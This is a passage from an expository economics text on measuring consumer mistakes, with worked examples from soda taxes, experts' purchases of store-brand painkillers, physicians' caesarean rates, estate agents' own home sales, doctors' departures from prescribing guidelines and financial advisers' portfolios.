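This stronger link is a reason to be careful with the 2.14 figure. Someone who remembers drinking a lot of soda last weekend may exaggerate both how much she usually drinks and how far she lacks self-control. The two answers would then be correlated even if self-control had no effect on drinking. Shopping records avoid this problem, but they miss much of what people drink. The two measures of consumption also agree poorly for individual households, with one explaining only 17 percent of the variation in the other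 (in logs). The researchers report results from both.

### From the bias to a tax

A soda tax also has to reflect the cost of soda to other people. Epidemiological simulations put the cost to the health system at about one cent an ounce, and insurers pay roughly 85 percent of such costs, so the external harm, e, is 0.85 cents an ounce. This could be too high, because obese workers may pay for their own health care through lower wages, and people who die younger claim less from Social Security.

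To value redistribution, the researchers assume that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to a household's income after tax. A dollar counts as $2.75 for a household with an income of $5,000 and as 31 cents for one with an income of $125,000. Poor people gain more of the benefit of correction, and σ, which measures this skew, is 0.2.

If the income tax stays as it is, the best soda tax is

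t = [γ̄(1 + σ) + e − pX] / (1 + X),

where p is the price and X measures how heavily the tax falls on the poor relative to how much it changes consumption. This is the formula from the last section, rearranged because the slope of demand depends on the price including the tax. X has the covariance between welfare weights and consumption on top, which is 6.72, plus 0.26 for the income tax that the government loses because people work slightly less. Underneath is average consumption, 46.48 ounces a week, times the elasticity, 1.39. So X is 6.98/64.6, or 0.108, and

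t = [0.93 × 1.2 + 0.85 − 3.63 × 0.108] / 1.108 = (1.966 − 0.392)/1.108 = 1.42 cents an ounce.

The calculation uses an average marginal bias of 0.93 instead of 0.91. The difference seems to come from weighting, because the average of the study's figures for nine income groups is 0.93 when each group is weighted by its share of the American population and its consumption.

A tax of 1.42 cents an ounce would add 39 percent to the average price, or 17 cents to a can. Allcott and colleagues give a range of 1 to 2.1 cents under a broad set of assumptions. The table below shows how the best tax, in cents per ounce, depends on the estimate of bias.

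| Estimate of bias | Income tax unchanged | Income tax also set optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.42 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported drinking instead of purchases | 2.13 | 0.96 |
| Self-control corrected for noisy answers | 1.70 | 0.64 |
| Self-control bias twice as large | 1.93 | 0.82 |
| Self-control bias half as large | 1.16 | 0.20 |
| Nutrition knowledge only | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| No bias | 0.41 | −0.40 |

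The range of 1 to 2.1 cents applies only to the first column of figures. If the government also reformed the income tax to reflect the same concern for the poor, the main estimate would fall to 0.41 cents. The redistributive part of the formula would then depend on differences in taste, which are even larger than differences in purchases because higher income by itself makes people buy slightly more soda. The researchers estimate that if everyone earned the same, households now earning above $100,000 would buy 184 fewer litres per adult than households now earning below $10,000. Because tastes differ this much, a soda tax is a costly way to help the poor, even though they make the larger mistakes.

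In the study's estimates for other elasticities, the best tax falls to 1.23 cents with an elasticity of 1 and rises to 1.57 cents with an elasticity of 2. These figures keep γ̄ at 0.93 cents, but this method calculates γ̄ by dividing by the elasticity, so γ̄ should change too. Recalculating γ̄ reverses the pattern. With an elasticity of 1, γ̄ rises to 1.29 cents and the best tax to about 1.61 cents. With an elasticity of 2, γ̄ falls to 0.65 cents and the best tax to about 1.26 cents.

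In the main estimate, the best tax produces a gain of $2.4 billion a year across the United States, or $7.86 per adult. A tax of one cent an ounce, the usual rate in American cities that tax soda, would produce a gain of $2.3 billion if every state and city adopted it. A government that wrongly assumed people were unbiased would choose 0.41 cents an ounce and gain only $1.4 billion. So a rough estimate of the bias is enough to get most of the benefit, provided the bias is real. For a single city, the best rate could be as low as 0.53 cents an ounce, because people can shop elsewhere.

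### Noise in the self-control answers

People who take the nutrition test twice get similar scores, with a reliability of 0.89. The self-control measure depends on a single question with four vague answers, and people may interpret words like "somewhat" and "mostly" differently. If the answers are partly random, many households with different scores have the same self-control and buy similar amounts, so self-control appears to matter less than it does.

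The researchers correct for noise in the self-control ratings with the 2,481 households in which both heads completed the survey. Each head rated both people's drinking, which gives two ratings of the same household. When the main shopper's rating is higher by 1, the other head's rating is higher by only 0.586 on average, controlling for the other variables. If the two people's errors are unrelated, the shortfall is due to noise in the first rating, and the true effect of self-control is 0.825/0.586, or 1.41. The coefficient on knowledge falls from 0.854 to 0.659, because some of the effect attributed to knowledge came from self-control. Together, these changes raise the best tax from 1.42 to 1.70 cents.

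The correction is too small if couples tend to make the same errors, as when neither partner notices how much soda they both drink, and too large if their errors tend to be opposite. Also, a woman who wants her husband to lose weight may both say that he drinks too much and buy less soda for the household, so her answer reflects her wishes as well as his self-control.

A second rating doesn't help with errors other than noise. Someone who dislikes soda will say that she doesn't drink too much of it, even if she has very little self-control in general. The method may then attribute her low purchases to self-control rather than taste. The taste questions should correct much of this error, but a rating from 0 to 10 measures taste only roughly.

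Ignorance also affects answers to the self-control questions, because someone who doesn't know that soda is bad for him has no reason to think he should drink less. The data fit this, since self-control makes more difference to purchases among people who know more about nutrition. Allowing for this interaction barely changes the estimates of γ.

### Does wanting to drink less show a mistake?

Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that people who say they drink more soda than they should may be describing what they would like to do if they had more money or fewer constraints. For example, a nurse who drinks cola to stay awake on night shifts might say this because she would drink less if she had a better job. Given the job she has, the cola may be a sensible choice, yet the method counts part of it as bias. Allcott and colleagues can't separate these aspirations from mistakes, so they calculate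 how much the best tax depends on the size of the bias. If the true self-control bias is half their estimate, the best tax is 1.16 cents.

Even if survey answers mean exactly what the researchers intended, they don't settle the dispute over plans and cravings from the first section. The soda survey favors plans because people judge their drinking while filling in a form, not while holding a cold drink. Giving plans and cravings equal weight would halve the self-control bias and lead to the same 1.16 cents.

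When people's plans conflict with their later choices, they sometimes show which they would rather follow. *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2019) describes a 2015 experiment in which Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger took advance orders for groceries and let people change them on delivery. People tended to switch to less healthy food, and a third of them wanted to limit their freedom to switch. For that third, there is a good case for trusting the advance order. The others may have been happy to change their minds, or may not have foreseen that they would. Such experiments also don't measure how much the switching costs people in dollars, so the soda study needed another method.

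Someone who thinks that cravings deserve as much respect as plans can still accept the part of the estimate that comes from nutrition knowledge. On that basis, the researchers put the best tax at 1.00 cent. But this figure includes some of the effect of self-control, because well-informed people also report more self-control. When the researchers leave out the self-control question, the coefficient on knowledge rises from 0.854 to 1.030. Keeping the original coefficient and giving self-control no weight would imply a tax of about 0.9 cents. That is still more than twice the 0.41 cents they estimate when nobody is biased, so the case for correcting mistakes about soda doesn't depend entirely on self-control.

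### Mistakes that the survey leaves out

The survey covers only two kinds of mistake and misses others. Someone may know that soda is unhealthy but not think about it in the shop. A thirsty shopper may buy too much because she expects to be just as thirsty later, which is projection bias. If these other mistakes also lead people to buy more soda, the study underestimates the optimal tax.

The nutrition test is also an indirect measure of what people believe about soda. It has questions on fibre, salt and body mass index as well as sugar, and none on how much harm a daily can of soda does. Allcott and colleagues decided against asking people directly what they think soda will do to their health, because they would then have needed to know the true harm and to have a theory of how beliefs affect purchases. They also doubt that an experiment could do better, since people learn about nutrition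 over many years and may forget a short lesson before they next go shopping.

All these estimates rely on the assumption, known as unconfoundedness, that bias is unrelated to any tastes the survey did not measure. The researchers call this the key weakness of their approach, and a later section examines it.

### Insurance, votes and lottery tickets

Allcott and colleagues built on Benjamin Handel and Jonathan Kolstad's (2015) study of how people choose health insurance. An employee who pays extra for generous cover may dislike risk, or he may misunderstand the cheaper plan, and his choice alone doesn't show which. If employees who understand both plans choose the cheaper one more often than similar colleagues who don't, some of what looks like dislike of risk is confusion. The political scientist Larry Bartels (1996) similarly compared informed and uninformed voters to estimate how ignorance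 affects American presidential elections. Both studies depend on the same assumption as the soda estimates, that the informed and uninformed people in the comparison would otherwise want the same things.

States keep part of the price of each lottery ticket, which works like a tax on playing. In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott, Taubinsky and Sial (2022) report that people who are bad with numbers or reason poorly about statistics buy more tickets, and that these and other signs of bias account for 43 percent of purchases. As with soda, the biases seem to be more common among people with low incomes.

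This is a larger share than the 31 percent for soda, yet the researchers conclude from their model that the big multistate lotto games raise welfare overall. Much of the demand remains after allowing for bias, and some people may buy tickets because they enjoy playing or imagining what they would do with the money. About 30 percent of proceeds go to the states for education and other programmes, and running the games costs little. The games may still harm people who spend heavily on them.

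## Experts' own purchases as a benchmark

The soda study used only a test score from its dietitians and predicted an informed household's purchases from the behaviour of everyone else. With enough experts in the data, a researcher can observe their purchases directly. Bronnenberg and colleagues did this for painkillers and found that pharmacists choose a national brand of headache remedy 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the average shopper. If pharmacists know what the brand is worth, the gap shows how much other people overbuy it.

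### Perceived value and true value

Suppose the national brand costs p dollars more than the store brand. A household thinks the national brand is worth v dollars more, but it is actually worth v* more. The household buys the national brand if v is at least p, but should buy it only if v* is at least p. In the terms of earlier sections, v reflects decision utility, v* reflects normative utility, and the bias γ is v − v*.

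If v is above p and v* is below it, the household would gain p − v* by switching to the store brand. The aspirin shopper in the first section, who loses $3.30 by buying Bayer, is in this position. A household that undervalues the name brand may wrongly buy the store brand, and would then gain v* − p by switching. When v and v* are both above p, or both below it, the household already buys the right product, so correcting its false belief gains it nothing.

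The model does not specify why v and v* differ, and v* can include comfort or familiarity as well as reliability. The central assumption is that experts and other people have the same v* and differ only in how they perceive it.

Under this assumption, if experts buy fewer national brands than other consumers at the same prices, the other consumers must be overvaluing those brands. Estimating how much those consumers lose is harder, because it requires knowing how small the price premium would have to be for experts to pay it.

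### Comparing shoppers in the same shops

Bronnenberg and colleagues used Nielsen Homescan records of more than 77 million shopping trips by 125,114 households between 2004 and 2011. They matched these records to surveys from 2008 and 2011 that asked panel members about their occupations. The 2011 survey also asked them to pick the active ingredients of Advil, Aleve, Bayer, Excedrin and Tylenol from a list, and to say whether store-brand painkillers are "just as safe" as national brands.

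The average respondent got 59 percent of the ingredients right. Nurses got 85 percent, pharmacists 89 percent and physicians 90 percent. Nurses did far better than lawyers, who have more schooling and higher incomes, so the test measures knowledge more specific than general education.

The researchers compared only products with the same active ingredient, form and strength. They also compared people who shopped at the same chain, in the same local market and in the same quarter, so that experts and non-experts faced similar prices and displays. They controlled for income, age, race, household composition and home ownership. Richer people buy more national brands and tend to be better educated, so leaving out income would hide some of the effect of education.

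Only 3.6 percent of households reported that there was no store-brand alternative the last time they bought a headache remedy. A store-brand pill cost 40 percent as much as the national brand on average, and 22 percent as much for aspirin.

### What pharmacists buy

Shoppers who know all five active ingredients choose store-brand headache remedies 19 percentage points more often than similar shoppers who know none. Knowledge may not be the cause, because people who want to save money may both buy store brands and read the labels. Occupation is better evidence, since few people become pharmacists because they prefer store-brand remedies. Pharmacists and physicians choose store brands 15 points more often than similar people in other occupations, and other health workers choose them 8 points more often.

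The gap for pharmacists and physicians is still 14 points among people who are not currently employed, so free samples or staff discounts at work probably don't fully explain it. The gap falls to a statistically insignificant 3 points among shoppers who know every active ingredient and think store brands are just as safe. This pattern is consistent with health workers buying differently mainly because of what they know and believe about the drugs.

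National brands make up 9 percent of pharmacists' purchases, and even that may overstate how often pharmacists choose to pay for one, because the store brand is sometimes out of stock and other members of the household also shop. Pharmacists who live alone buy national brands 5 percent of the time, though the data include only 22 of them.

### Chefs, and the limits of expertise

The second group of experts is chefs. Store brands make up 77 percent of their salt, sugar and baking soda purchases, compared with 60 percent for the average consumer. With the same controls as before, the difference is 12 percentage points. Less money is at stake than with painkillers, because store brands of these staples are only 8 percent cheaper on average.

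Pharmacists and physicians buy store-brand pantry staples about as often as similar shoppers do. Their store-brand share is 0.2 percentage points higher, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 5 points. This supports using experts as a benchmark, because if pharmacists bought store-brand aspirin out of thrift or a dislike of advertising, they would probably buy more store-brand sugar too.

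Chefs are a harder case, because the store-brand share of their headache remedy purchases is also 11 points higher. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of chefs' knowledge carries over to headache remedies. Another possibility is that chefs have different tastes and care less about brands in general, but their other purchases count against this. Across 241 categories of food and drink, chefs are more likely than others to buy the store brand in 148 and less likely in 93, and on average being a chef lowers the chance of buying the national brand by only 2 percent.

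The pattern is stronger in health products. Being a pharmacist or physician lowers the chance of buying the national brand by about a quarter on average across 50 categories, and raises store-brand buying in 34 of them, but not all. Knowledge of active ingredients makes more difference for medicines than for bandages or eye care. It also tends to matter more where manufacturers advertise heavily, which is consistent with advertising giving uninformed people an inflated view of the brand.

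### When experts disagree, or pay for the brand themselves

The benchmark is most convincing when experts nearly all make the same choice. Since pharmacists almost always buy store-brand painkillers, a researcher can recommend store brands to an ordinary shopper without knowing which pharmacists share her tastes. If half the pharmacists bought the national brand, the researcher would not know which half the shopper should copy.

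In that case, a comparison of market shares can also miss mistakes. For example, half of all chefs might buy a national brand of ketchup because they like it better, while the other half prefer the store brand. If half of other shoppers also buy the national brand, the benchmark shows no error, even though the people buying it may be the ones who would prefer the store brand if they tried both. The equivalent price metric from the second section has the same weakness.

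If experts pay for a brand as often as everyone else does, the most natural explanation is that the brand is better in some way. Contact lens solution may be an example, since some eye specialists worry about the quality of store brands and so recommend national ones. Most food is probably another, because recipes vary and people can taste the difference. But experts may also share the public's mistake, especially if their training doesn't cover the comparison. A chef knows that sugar is the same whatever the brand, but may never have compared two supermarket cereals without seeing the boxes.

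Blind tastings suggest this concern is real. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2020), in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, had shoppers taste a retailer's own foods and the leading national brands in three large product categories. Most people thought they were unlikely to pick the retailer's product, but an overwhelming majority did. If chefs would be equally surprised, their purchases understate how often brand names mislead people about food.

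### From the gap to a welfare figure

To calculate how much consumers lose from their mistakes, Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that the brand's true value is a fixed fraction of its perceived value, v* = λv. If λ is 1, people judge the brand correctly, and if λ is 0, the brand is worth nothing extra to anyone. An expert buys the brand when λv is at least the premium p, that is, when v is at least p/λ. She behaves like an ordinary shopper who faces a premium of p/λ instead of p.

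So the researchers need to know how high the premium would have to be for ordinary shoppers to buy as few national brands as experts do. They assume that perceived values follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose spread is set by a number σ. If S is the store brand's share among ordinary shoppers and S′ its share among experts, then

p/λ = p + σ[ln(S′/(1 − S′)) − ln(S/(1 − S))].

They infer σ from the manufacturer's price. A large σ means that some people value the brand much more than others, so a high price drives away relatively few buyers. If the manufacturer maximises profit, its markup over production cost is σ/S.

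For headache remedies, the national brand sells for 6.04 times its production cost and the store brand for 2.05 times, so the premium is 3.99 times the cost. The store brand's share, S, is 0.742, so σ is 0.742 × 5.04, or 3.74. If everyone were as informed as a pharmacist or physician, that share would be 0.883. The formula then gives p/λ = 7.6 and λ = 0.53. This calculation is approximate because it uses averages, while the study fits each of six types of headache remedy separately. On these figures, the brand is worth about half of what people think. A household that values it at 6 times the production cost should value it at 3.2, and loses 0.8 by paying the premium. One that values it at 9 should value it at 4.7, and is right to buy it.

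With prices fixed, making everyone as informed as a pharmacist or physician would reduce spending on headache remedies by 13.5 percent. But many of those who switched would give up something they liked about the brand, a loss equal to 9.7 percent of spending, so consumer surplus would rise by 3.8 percent. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.1.

The 3.8 percent figure also relies on treating the experts' few remaining national-brand purchases as evidence of true value. If those purchases were entirely due to store brands being out of stock and to other family members' choices, λ would be 0 and shoppers would gain the full premium they now pay, about 27 percent of spending at the study's prices and market shares.

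### What happens when prices change

Manufacturers would change their prices if the public were better informed. Once people valued the brand about half as much, they would also differ less in how much they valued it, so a high price would lose the manufacturer more customers. The table shows the results for headache remedies, with changes in profit and surplus as a percentage of current spending.

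| | Now | Everyone informed, prices fixed | Everyone informed, prices adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| National brands' share of pills | 26% | 12% | 29% |
| National-brand price ÷ production cost | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Consumer surplus | – | +3.8% | +15.0% |
| Manufacturer's profit | – | −18.8% | −14.1% |
| Retailers' profit | – | +5.3% | −1.0% |
| Total surplus | – | −9.7% | 0.0% |

After the price cut, informed consumers would buy slightly more national brands than uninformed consumers do today. Most of their gain would come from paying less, and very little from choosing better. Pharmacists would also benefit, since they currently face prices set for people who overvalue the brand.

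Correcting the mistake would reduce total surplus, the sum of consumers' gains and firms' profits, if prices stayed fixed. The model assumes that the two products cost the same to make, so a shopper who gives up a brand she slightly prefers saves money, but society saves no resources. When prices adjust, total surplus is almost unchanged and the consumers' gain comes out of firms' profits, so the mistake mainly transfers money from shoppers to manufacturers.

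The effects are smaller elsewhere. With prices free to adjust, consumer surplus would rise by about 4 percent of spending in other health categories and 3 percent in pantry staples, and would hardly change in other food and drink. At current prices, the average household would gain $7.92 a year from having a pharmacist's or physician's knowledge of health products and a chef's knowledge of food. The national total would be about $0.9 billion, or about 2 percent of the $44 billion that shoppers could save by always buying store brands, though the larger figure also covers some other products.

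Bronnenberg and colleagues describe the price and welfare results as suggestive illustrations, because they depend on strong assumptions about how firms compete. The model also leaves out longer-run changes. If customers were informed, manufacturers might advertise less or introduce different products, and people might buy more or less medicine in total.

### When the benefit depends on the belief

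The method fails if knowing the facts changes how well a product works. Suppose a woman's headaches improve more with the national brand because she believes in it, and the extra relief is worth $6 to her. She pays $4.30 more for the brand. If someone convinces her that the pills are identical, she saves $4.30 but loses $6 of relief, so she is $1.70 worse off. With pharmacists as the benchmark, the estimated gain would be $4.30, because a pharmacist expects no extra relief from the brand, gets none and so has no reason to buy it.

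Watching more experts would not solve this problem, because their knowledge removes the benefit the researcher needs to measure. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that drug brands have placebo effects, but their model can't include them. Something similar seems to happen with food. *This Cannot Be a Private Label* reports that people prefer the taste of national brands when they know which is which, and of store brands when they don't. People eating at home have normally seen the package, so the blind test may be the worse guide to what they will enjoy.

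### Facts, effort and trust

A pharmacist also differs from other shoppers in ways that giving them a list of active ingredients would not change. She knows which facts matter and how to use them, and she can compare two packets in seconds. As Benjamin Handel and Joshua Schwartzstein argued in 2018, her purchases may differ from other people's because getting and using information takes her less effort, not because other people hold false beliefs. If it would take someone several hours a year to save $7.92, staying uninformed may be sensible. Telling him the answer would still help him, but it would be harder to justify taxing the brand to correct a mistake.

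Researchers can separate the effort of finding information from doubts about quality in Swedish pharmacies, because pharmacists there must by law tell patients which equivalent drug is cheapest. Patients usually pay the difference if they want another. *Switching Costs, Brand Premia and Behavioral Pricing in the Pharmaceutical Market* (Janssen 2020) compares patients trained as physicians with other patients, using prescriptions for the whole Swedish population from 2010 to 2016. Patients without medical training were 4.9 percentage points, or 26 percent, more likely to pay extra for a painkiller. For antibiotics, the difference was 2.5 points, also 26 percent.

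Janssen concludes that inattention can't explain these gaps, since everyone hears about the cheaper drug at the counter. He thinks it more likely that patients doubt the drugs are equivalent. His percentages also imply that patients trained as physicians paid extra for well over a tenth of their painkillers, so they chose the cheaper drug less consistently than the American pharmacists did.

He also simulated a market in which everyone chose like a medical expert, with the brand premium limited to 5 percent of the retail price. Prices fell by 2.7 percent and patients' costs by 3.0 percent. In the American simulation, the national-brand price fell by more than a third. The Swedish effect may be so much smaller because Swedish patients already hear about cheaper alternatives.

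Habit explains some of the refusals in Sweden. Patients who had taken the same painkiller the month before were 3.2 percentage points more likely to pay extra for it. *The right pharmaceutical at the right price* (2024), a report from the Swedish research institute SNS, found that patients who had to switch because their drug left the market were 39 percent less likely to refuse a substitute later. The switch may have broken a habit or corrected a false belief. Either way, if the brand had given most of these patients noticeably more relief, we would expect them to refuse more often after trying the alternative.

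## Doctors, estate agents and financial advisers choosing for themselves

Pharmacists' purchases can serve as a benchmark for other shoppers only if pharmacists are right about aspirin. They probably are, because the facts about aspirin are simple. It is harder to be sure that doctors are right about surgery, or financial advisers about investment funds. Several researchers have tested whether experts are right by looking at what they choose when their own health or money is at stake.

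Doctors may have an operation less often than other patients for three reasons. They may know that it rarely helps, in which case other patients are having it by mistake. Their colleagues may take more care over the alternative treatment when the patient is a doctor, which makes the alternative better for doctors than for other patients, who may be right to choose the operation. Or doctors may have different costs or tastes, for example because they can't take a month off work, and then we learn nothing about other patients from doctors' choices.

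### Caesareans among doctors

In a 1993 Swiss survey, physicians reported having major operations about a third less often than other people, but this comparison can't separate the three reasons. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, came closer to separating them by studying caesareans in the United States. An obstetrician there usually earns a few hundred dollars more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, and the operation takes less time on average. A woman in labour can't easily get a second opinion, so she usually has to trust the obstetrician's advice.

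Johnson and Rehavi describe the problem with a simple model. Let z be a patient's medical need for a caesarean, and z* the level above which the operation is best for her health. The obstetrician earns an extra π by operating, and thinks there is a probability q that the patient is informed. An uninformed patient accepts whatever the obstetrician recommends. An informed patient agrees only to the right treatment, and the worse the advice, the more it annoys her. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends a caesarean whenever

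z ≥ z* − (1 − q)π/(2q).

If π is 1, the threshold is 1.5 units too low when q is 0.25, 0.5 units too low when q is 0.5, and right when q is 1. If the obstetrician loses by operating, π is negative, the threshold is too high, and uninformed patients have too few caesareans. So financial incentives should affect the treatment of uninformed patients but not of informed ones.

To test this, Johnson and Rehavi linked Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 to the state's list of licensed physicians. They studied 582,528 first births of a single baby to mothers aged 24 to 45, in families where at least one parent had a college degree. Of these births, 3,286 were to physicians. They compared physicians with other mothers of similar age, education, race, neighbourhood income and medical risk.

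In ordinary hospitals, physicians giving birth were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, whose rate was about 29 percent. Among women in the same hospital the gap was 1.7 points, so physicians' choice of hospital explains only about a fifth of the overall gap. Physicians were just as likely as other mothers to have a planned caesarean, and the whole gap comes from caesareans performed after labour had begun. This suggests that physicians did not simply have a stronger preference for vaginal birth.

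About 15 percent of Californian births take place in hospitals that belong to a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that in this case runs its own hospitals and pays most of its doctors a salary. These hospitals save money when women give birth without surgery. After adjusting for risk, the caesarean rate among mothers who were not physicians was 4.9 percentage points lower there than in other hospitals. The rate among mothers who were physicians was about the same in both settings, so in HMO hospitals it was about 3.5 points higher than the rate among other mothers.

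A preference for avoiding surgery can't easily explain this reversal, because physicians had more surgery than other mothers in the hospitals that discouraged it. However, the result depends on only 520 births to physicians in HMO hospitals, and the physicians who chose those hospitals may have been unusual. Johnson and Rehavi found no sign of this in how far the women travelled to give birth.

Physicians' lower caesarean rate does not seem to be due to the higher cost of their time off work. That cost should also deter other women who work for themselves, but in the same study self-employed women and business owners had about the same rate as other educated mothers. Physicians were also more likely than other mothers to have an epidural or an induced labour, so they do not dislike medical intervention in general.

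### Knowledge or better care?

Johnson and Rehavi say they can't entirely rule out professional courtesy. How much this matters for the benchmark depends on the form it takes. An obstetrician might ignore her fee when the patient is a colleague and recommend what she thinks best. The colleague's treatment would still be a good guide to what an informed patient would choose. But the obstetrician might also check on a colleague more often and notice problems sooner, making it safe to let labour continue longer. A patient who received less attention could endanger herself by refusing a caesarean in the same situation.

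If obstetricians did give colleagues extra care, they didn't bill for it. Hospital charges for physicians and their babies were 2.6 percent lower than for other mothers in the same hospital. Honest advice also explains better than closer attention why physicians had more caesareans than other mothers in HMO hospitals, because closer attention should reduce caesareans everywhere.

The evidence on health is harder to interpret. Outside HMO hospitals, physician mothers had fewer infections, and their rate of serious tears was 1.2 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 8.9 percent. Their babies also had slightly fewer injuries. This counts against the idea that physicians avoid surgery by taking bigger risks. But tears happen in vaginal births, which physicians had more often, so the lower rate could also reflect more careful attention during delivery.

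Texan records include parents' occupations, and Johnson and Rehavi could also find most physicians' specialties. Mothers in specialties relevant to childbirth, including obstetrics, surgery and anaesthesiology, were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean than mothers who were not physicians. For mothers in other specialties, the gap was only about 1 point. If the gap existed only because obstetricians favoured all doctors equally, it shouldn't vary by specialty. But surgeons and anaesthetists are more likely than other doctors to have worked with the person delivering their baby, so they may receive more favours as well as know more.

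The results for fathers are mixed. When the father was a physician in a relevant specialty, the mother was 1.9 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean. When he was a physician in another specialty, the estimates imply that she was about 2 percentage points more likely to have one than if neither parent was a physician, which neither knowledge nor courtesy easily explains.

Even if knowledge explains the whole gap, physicians' choices are a guide only to what is best for the patient. Insurance covers much of the cost of a caesarean, so even an informed patient has little reason to consider it. Johnson and Rehavi point out that the best caesarean rate for society may be even lower.

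### Estate agents selling their own homes

Estate agents have a similar conflict of interest. American sellers usually pay a commission of 6 percent, but the seller's agent keeps only about 1.5 percent of the price after the other agent and the firms take their shares, according to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. If a seller waits for an offer $10,000 higher, she gains $9,400 and her agent gains $150. The agent may prefer to move on to the next client and tell her to accept the first offer.

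When estate agents sell their own homes, they receive the full benefit of waiting. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compares about 3,300 such sales with the rest of a sample of 98,000 in suburban Chicago. Controlling for location, characteristics and condition, it finds that agents' homes sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The gap was larger where agents had a bigger information advantage over their clients.

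A difference in patience is unlikely to explain much of the gap. On a $300,000 house, 3.7 percent is $11,100, so the average client would be giving up more than $1,000 for each day saved by selling sooner. Some sellers are in a hurry, but few would knowingly pay that much. Agents' homes may also be better in ways the records don't show, for example because agents know which repairs impress buyers, but this less clearly explains why the gap is larger where agents know more than their clients.

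Agents may also work harder to sell their own homes, just as an obstetrician may give a colleague extra care. A client who knew everything her agent knows could hold out for a better offer, but she couldn't make the agent show the house more often. The 3.7 percent is therefore better understood as the cost of depending on an agent whose interests differ from the seller's, and informing sellers would recover only part of it.

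### Doctors who ignore the guidelines

If patients received poor treatment mainly because they lacked knowledge, doctors should receive much better treatment than everyone else. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021) compared the care that military physicians and other US military personnel received. The physicians were only slightly more likely to avoid care that health policy experts consider low-value, or to receive care the experts consider high-value, according to *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022). Frakes, Gruber and Jena concluded that giving patients more information would do little to improve their treatment.

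A small gap can also have other causes. Physicians may disagree with the policy experts about which care is worthwhile. They may also have less control as patients than their knowledge would suggest. Johnson and Rehavi note that a hospital's standard practice limits even a physician's choices. In that case, physicians do not receive quite the care they would choose, so comparing their care with other people's understates the value of knowledge.

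Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close family in Sweden followed official guidelines on prescription drugs less often than other patients did. They studied 63 guidelines between 2005 and 2017. For example, people should take statins after a heart attack, and women should avoid certain antidepressants during pregnancy. The data cover 5.9 million people, of whom about 149,000 were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child. For each guideline, the researchers compared people of similar age, income and education to whom it applied.

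People without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for similar people who were doctors or had one in the close family. When the researchers counted only doctors themselves as experts, the gap grew from 3.8 to 8.4 percentage points. Doctors and their close family followed 41 of the 63 guidelines less often than other people did, and the difference was statistically significant for 20 of these. They followed only three guidelines significantly more often.

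Doctors' high incomes don't explain why they follow guidelines less often, because richer people tend to follow them more. Controlling for five serious health conditions made little difference to the gap. The gap was also similar for guidelines against taking a drug (3.4 points) and guidelines in favour of taking one (2.9 points). If doctors and their families, who take more prescription drugs, were too comfortable with medication, they should mainly break the guidelines against taking a drug.

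Finkelstein and colleagues think that medical knowledge gives people the information or confidence to ignore advice that they believe is wrong for them. The gap was larger where the advice was weaker. It was 2.3 points for drugs that doctors should prescribe in pregnancy only when clearly needed, and 1.2 points for drugs that pregnant women should not take at all.

The largest gap, 5.2 points, was for antibiotics. Patients are supposed to start with a drug that targets fewer kinds of bacteria, partly because overuse of the stronger drugs harms public health. A doctor who takes the stronger drug may be choosing correctly for herself but harming others. The tax formula in the second section counts that harm to others in e, not in the bias γ. A researcher who used doctors as the benchmark for antibiotics would have to add e separately.

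For the other guidelines, it isn't clear who is making the mistake. Other patients may follow the guidelines too closely, or doctors may make more mistakes with their own medicines than the people they treat do with theirs. Finkelstein and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Swedes with a health professional in the family are healthier overall, but other studies find that patients do worse when practitioners depart from prescribing guidelines. Neither finding shows whether the departures in this study did any harm, which would require knowing what happened to the patients' health.

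The same profession can therefore be a good benchmark for one decision and a doubtful one for another. Doctors who turn down a branded painkiller almost certainly have the facts right.

### Financial advisers who take their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses the accounts of Canadian advisers and their clients to test the common view that financial advice is expensive because advisers earn commission on expensive funds. If so, advisers should avoid those funds in their own accounts, as estate agents avoid selling their own homes too quickly. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that a 2017 version of the study covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two mutual fund dealers from 1999 to 2013.

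The advisers mostly invested as they told their clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, held too few kinds of investment, and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Only 1.2 percent of the average adviser's portfolio was in passive funds, which cheaply track a market index, compared with 1.5 percent for the average client. Advisers' net returns were −3 percent a year, about the same as their clients'. The researchers estimated each account's performance relative to what its exposure to the market would predict, so this figure seems to be a shortfall against that benchmark rather than an outright loss.

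Advisers kept holding expensive portfolios after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade by buying expensive funds themselves. Some of this could be habit, but it is hard to see how a conflict of interest could explain it. Conflicts still play some part. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015), in *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier version of the study, found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests.

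Differences in taste don't explain the similarity between advisers' and clients' portfolios either. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) found in *Retail Financial Advice* that Canadian advisers put clients into similar portfolios whatever their attitude to risk or stage of life. An adviser's own portfolio predicted a client's well, even after controlling for the client's characteristics. The clients therefore hold what their advisers believe in, rather than having reached the same conclusion independently.

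If a researcher applied the method from the last section to these data, advisers would take the place of pharmacists and passive funds the place of store brands. Advisers bought slightly fewer passive funds than their clients did, so the formula would imply that clients slightly undervalue expensive funds. It would not detect a mistake that costs both groups around 3 percent a year.

### When an expert's choice is a usable benchmark

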